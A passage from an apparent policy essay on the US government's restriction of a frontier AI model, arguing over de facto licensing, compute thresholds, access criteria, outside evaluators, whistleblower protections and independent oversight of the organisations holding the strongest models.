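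Conner calls the result de facto licensing, and people across the political spectrum agree. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) says that a testing programme presented as voluntary was really involuntary. In theory a company could refuse and sue, and Just Security, a legal website, argued that courts would quickly stop any compulsory permit system with no basis in statute. But a company that sues may spend months without a product to sell, and the government can punish it in other ways, as the Pentagon did to Anthropic.

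The government had a reasonable case for acting against Mythos. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), also by Conner, accepts that the action may have been legitimate. Anthropic itself thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. The objection is to acting without published rules. Conner points out that a president could secretly let the Republican National Committee use a new model before an election and deny it to the Democrats.

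De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, reports that about 100 organisations have early access under unpublished criteria. She wants the government to define which models are covered, release them by default when the time runs out, publish who qualifies for access, give reasons and allow appeals, and report yearly figures. The Wiretap Act already has rough equivalents of most of these. The government can meet these demands while keeping its hacking tests secret, just as it has long published the encryption key length that requires an export licence while keeping its assessment methods classified.

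Choosing a threshold that lasts is harder. Earlier American proposals covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and the EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵. Developers can predict how many calculations a model will need before training, but a threshold based on that number loses force as systems improve, much as an accuracy standard does. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year, matching a model that takes 10²⁶ calculations today would take about 10²⁵ in just over two years, below the American line. A threshold based on tested ability wouldn't have this problem, although abilities are getting harder to measure.

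None of this works on a model whose weights are already public. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still help, but only if they target the right chokepoints.

### Outside evaluators and staff who report abuse

Outside evaluators can tell the public what a model is able to do, which matters most when a company does not release its best model. Britain's AI Security Institute publishes many of its results. De Mooy reports that, days after Trump signed the order, the US government told its own testing centre to stop publishing assessments.

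Evaluators usually depend on developers for access. They also measure a model's capabilities, which don't show whether its owner is using it to abuse power. LawAI, a legal research group, has called for compulsory reporting of serious incidents, powers to investigate them, and more information about the models companies use internally. An outside auditor with access to logs of that internal use would be more likely to catch misuse by the company itself.

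Until such logs exist, the most likely source is an employee. A 2025 California law forbids the largest AI developers from punishing safety staff who report catastrophic dangers, but it defines those mainly as mass casualties or very large losses. It probably would not protect an employee who reported that the company was secretly giving a politician its best model. Protection also needs to cover government employees, since police analysts and officials may be the only people who see how the state uses a system.

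### Who should hold the strongest models?

Restricting access to a model limits misuse by the public but gives more control to the organisations that keep access. If one user in 100,000 is dangerous, a model that only 100 organisations can use probably has no dangerous users. But those organisations can do things that nobody else can match or check, and a government that chooses them can cut off any that displease it.

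Restricting a model for a fixed time can ease the conflict. Defenders use it first to find and repair flaws, and then everyone gets it. This suits hacking much better than biological weapons, because software companies can issue patches but a country can't protect its population in 30 days.

The government could also widen the group by publishing criteria that let universities, small firms and news organisations qualify. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that large companies have been the main readers of the American rules and open-source developers were largely left out. Each new member adds some risk of a leak, and a university would still have far less computing power than a large company.

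The Center for American Progress wants any restriction to come with compulsory disclosure, court review and perhaps a way for Congress to overturn it. These safeguards would bind the state directly. But courts tend to defer to the government on national security, as two of the three judges in Washington did over Anthropic's supply chain label, and the president's party may control Congress. Requiring the government to go to court first would help. State boards could once censor films in the United States, but in 1965 the Supreme Court held that a censor had to decide quickly and then persuade a judge. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any licensing of models should include free speech protections, whether or not the weights count as speech.

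The remaining approach is to accept that a few organisations will hold the strongest models, restrict what those organisations may do, and have several bodies oversee them. If three overseers work independently and each has an even chance of noticing an abuse, all three will miss it about one time in eight. If one president appoints all three and they tend to overlook the same things, they could all miss it nearly half the time. A court, a foreign institute with its own access and an auditor who answers to Congress would be harder to capture together than three offices in the same government, but a government would have to agree to give them access.
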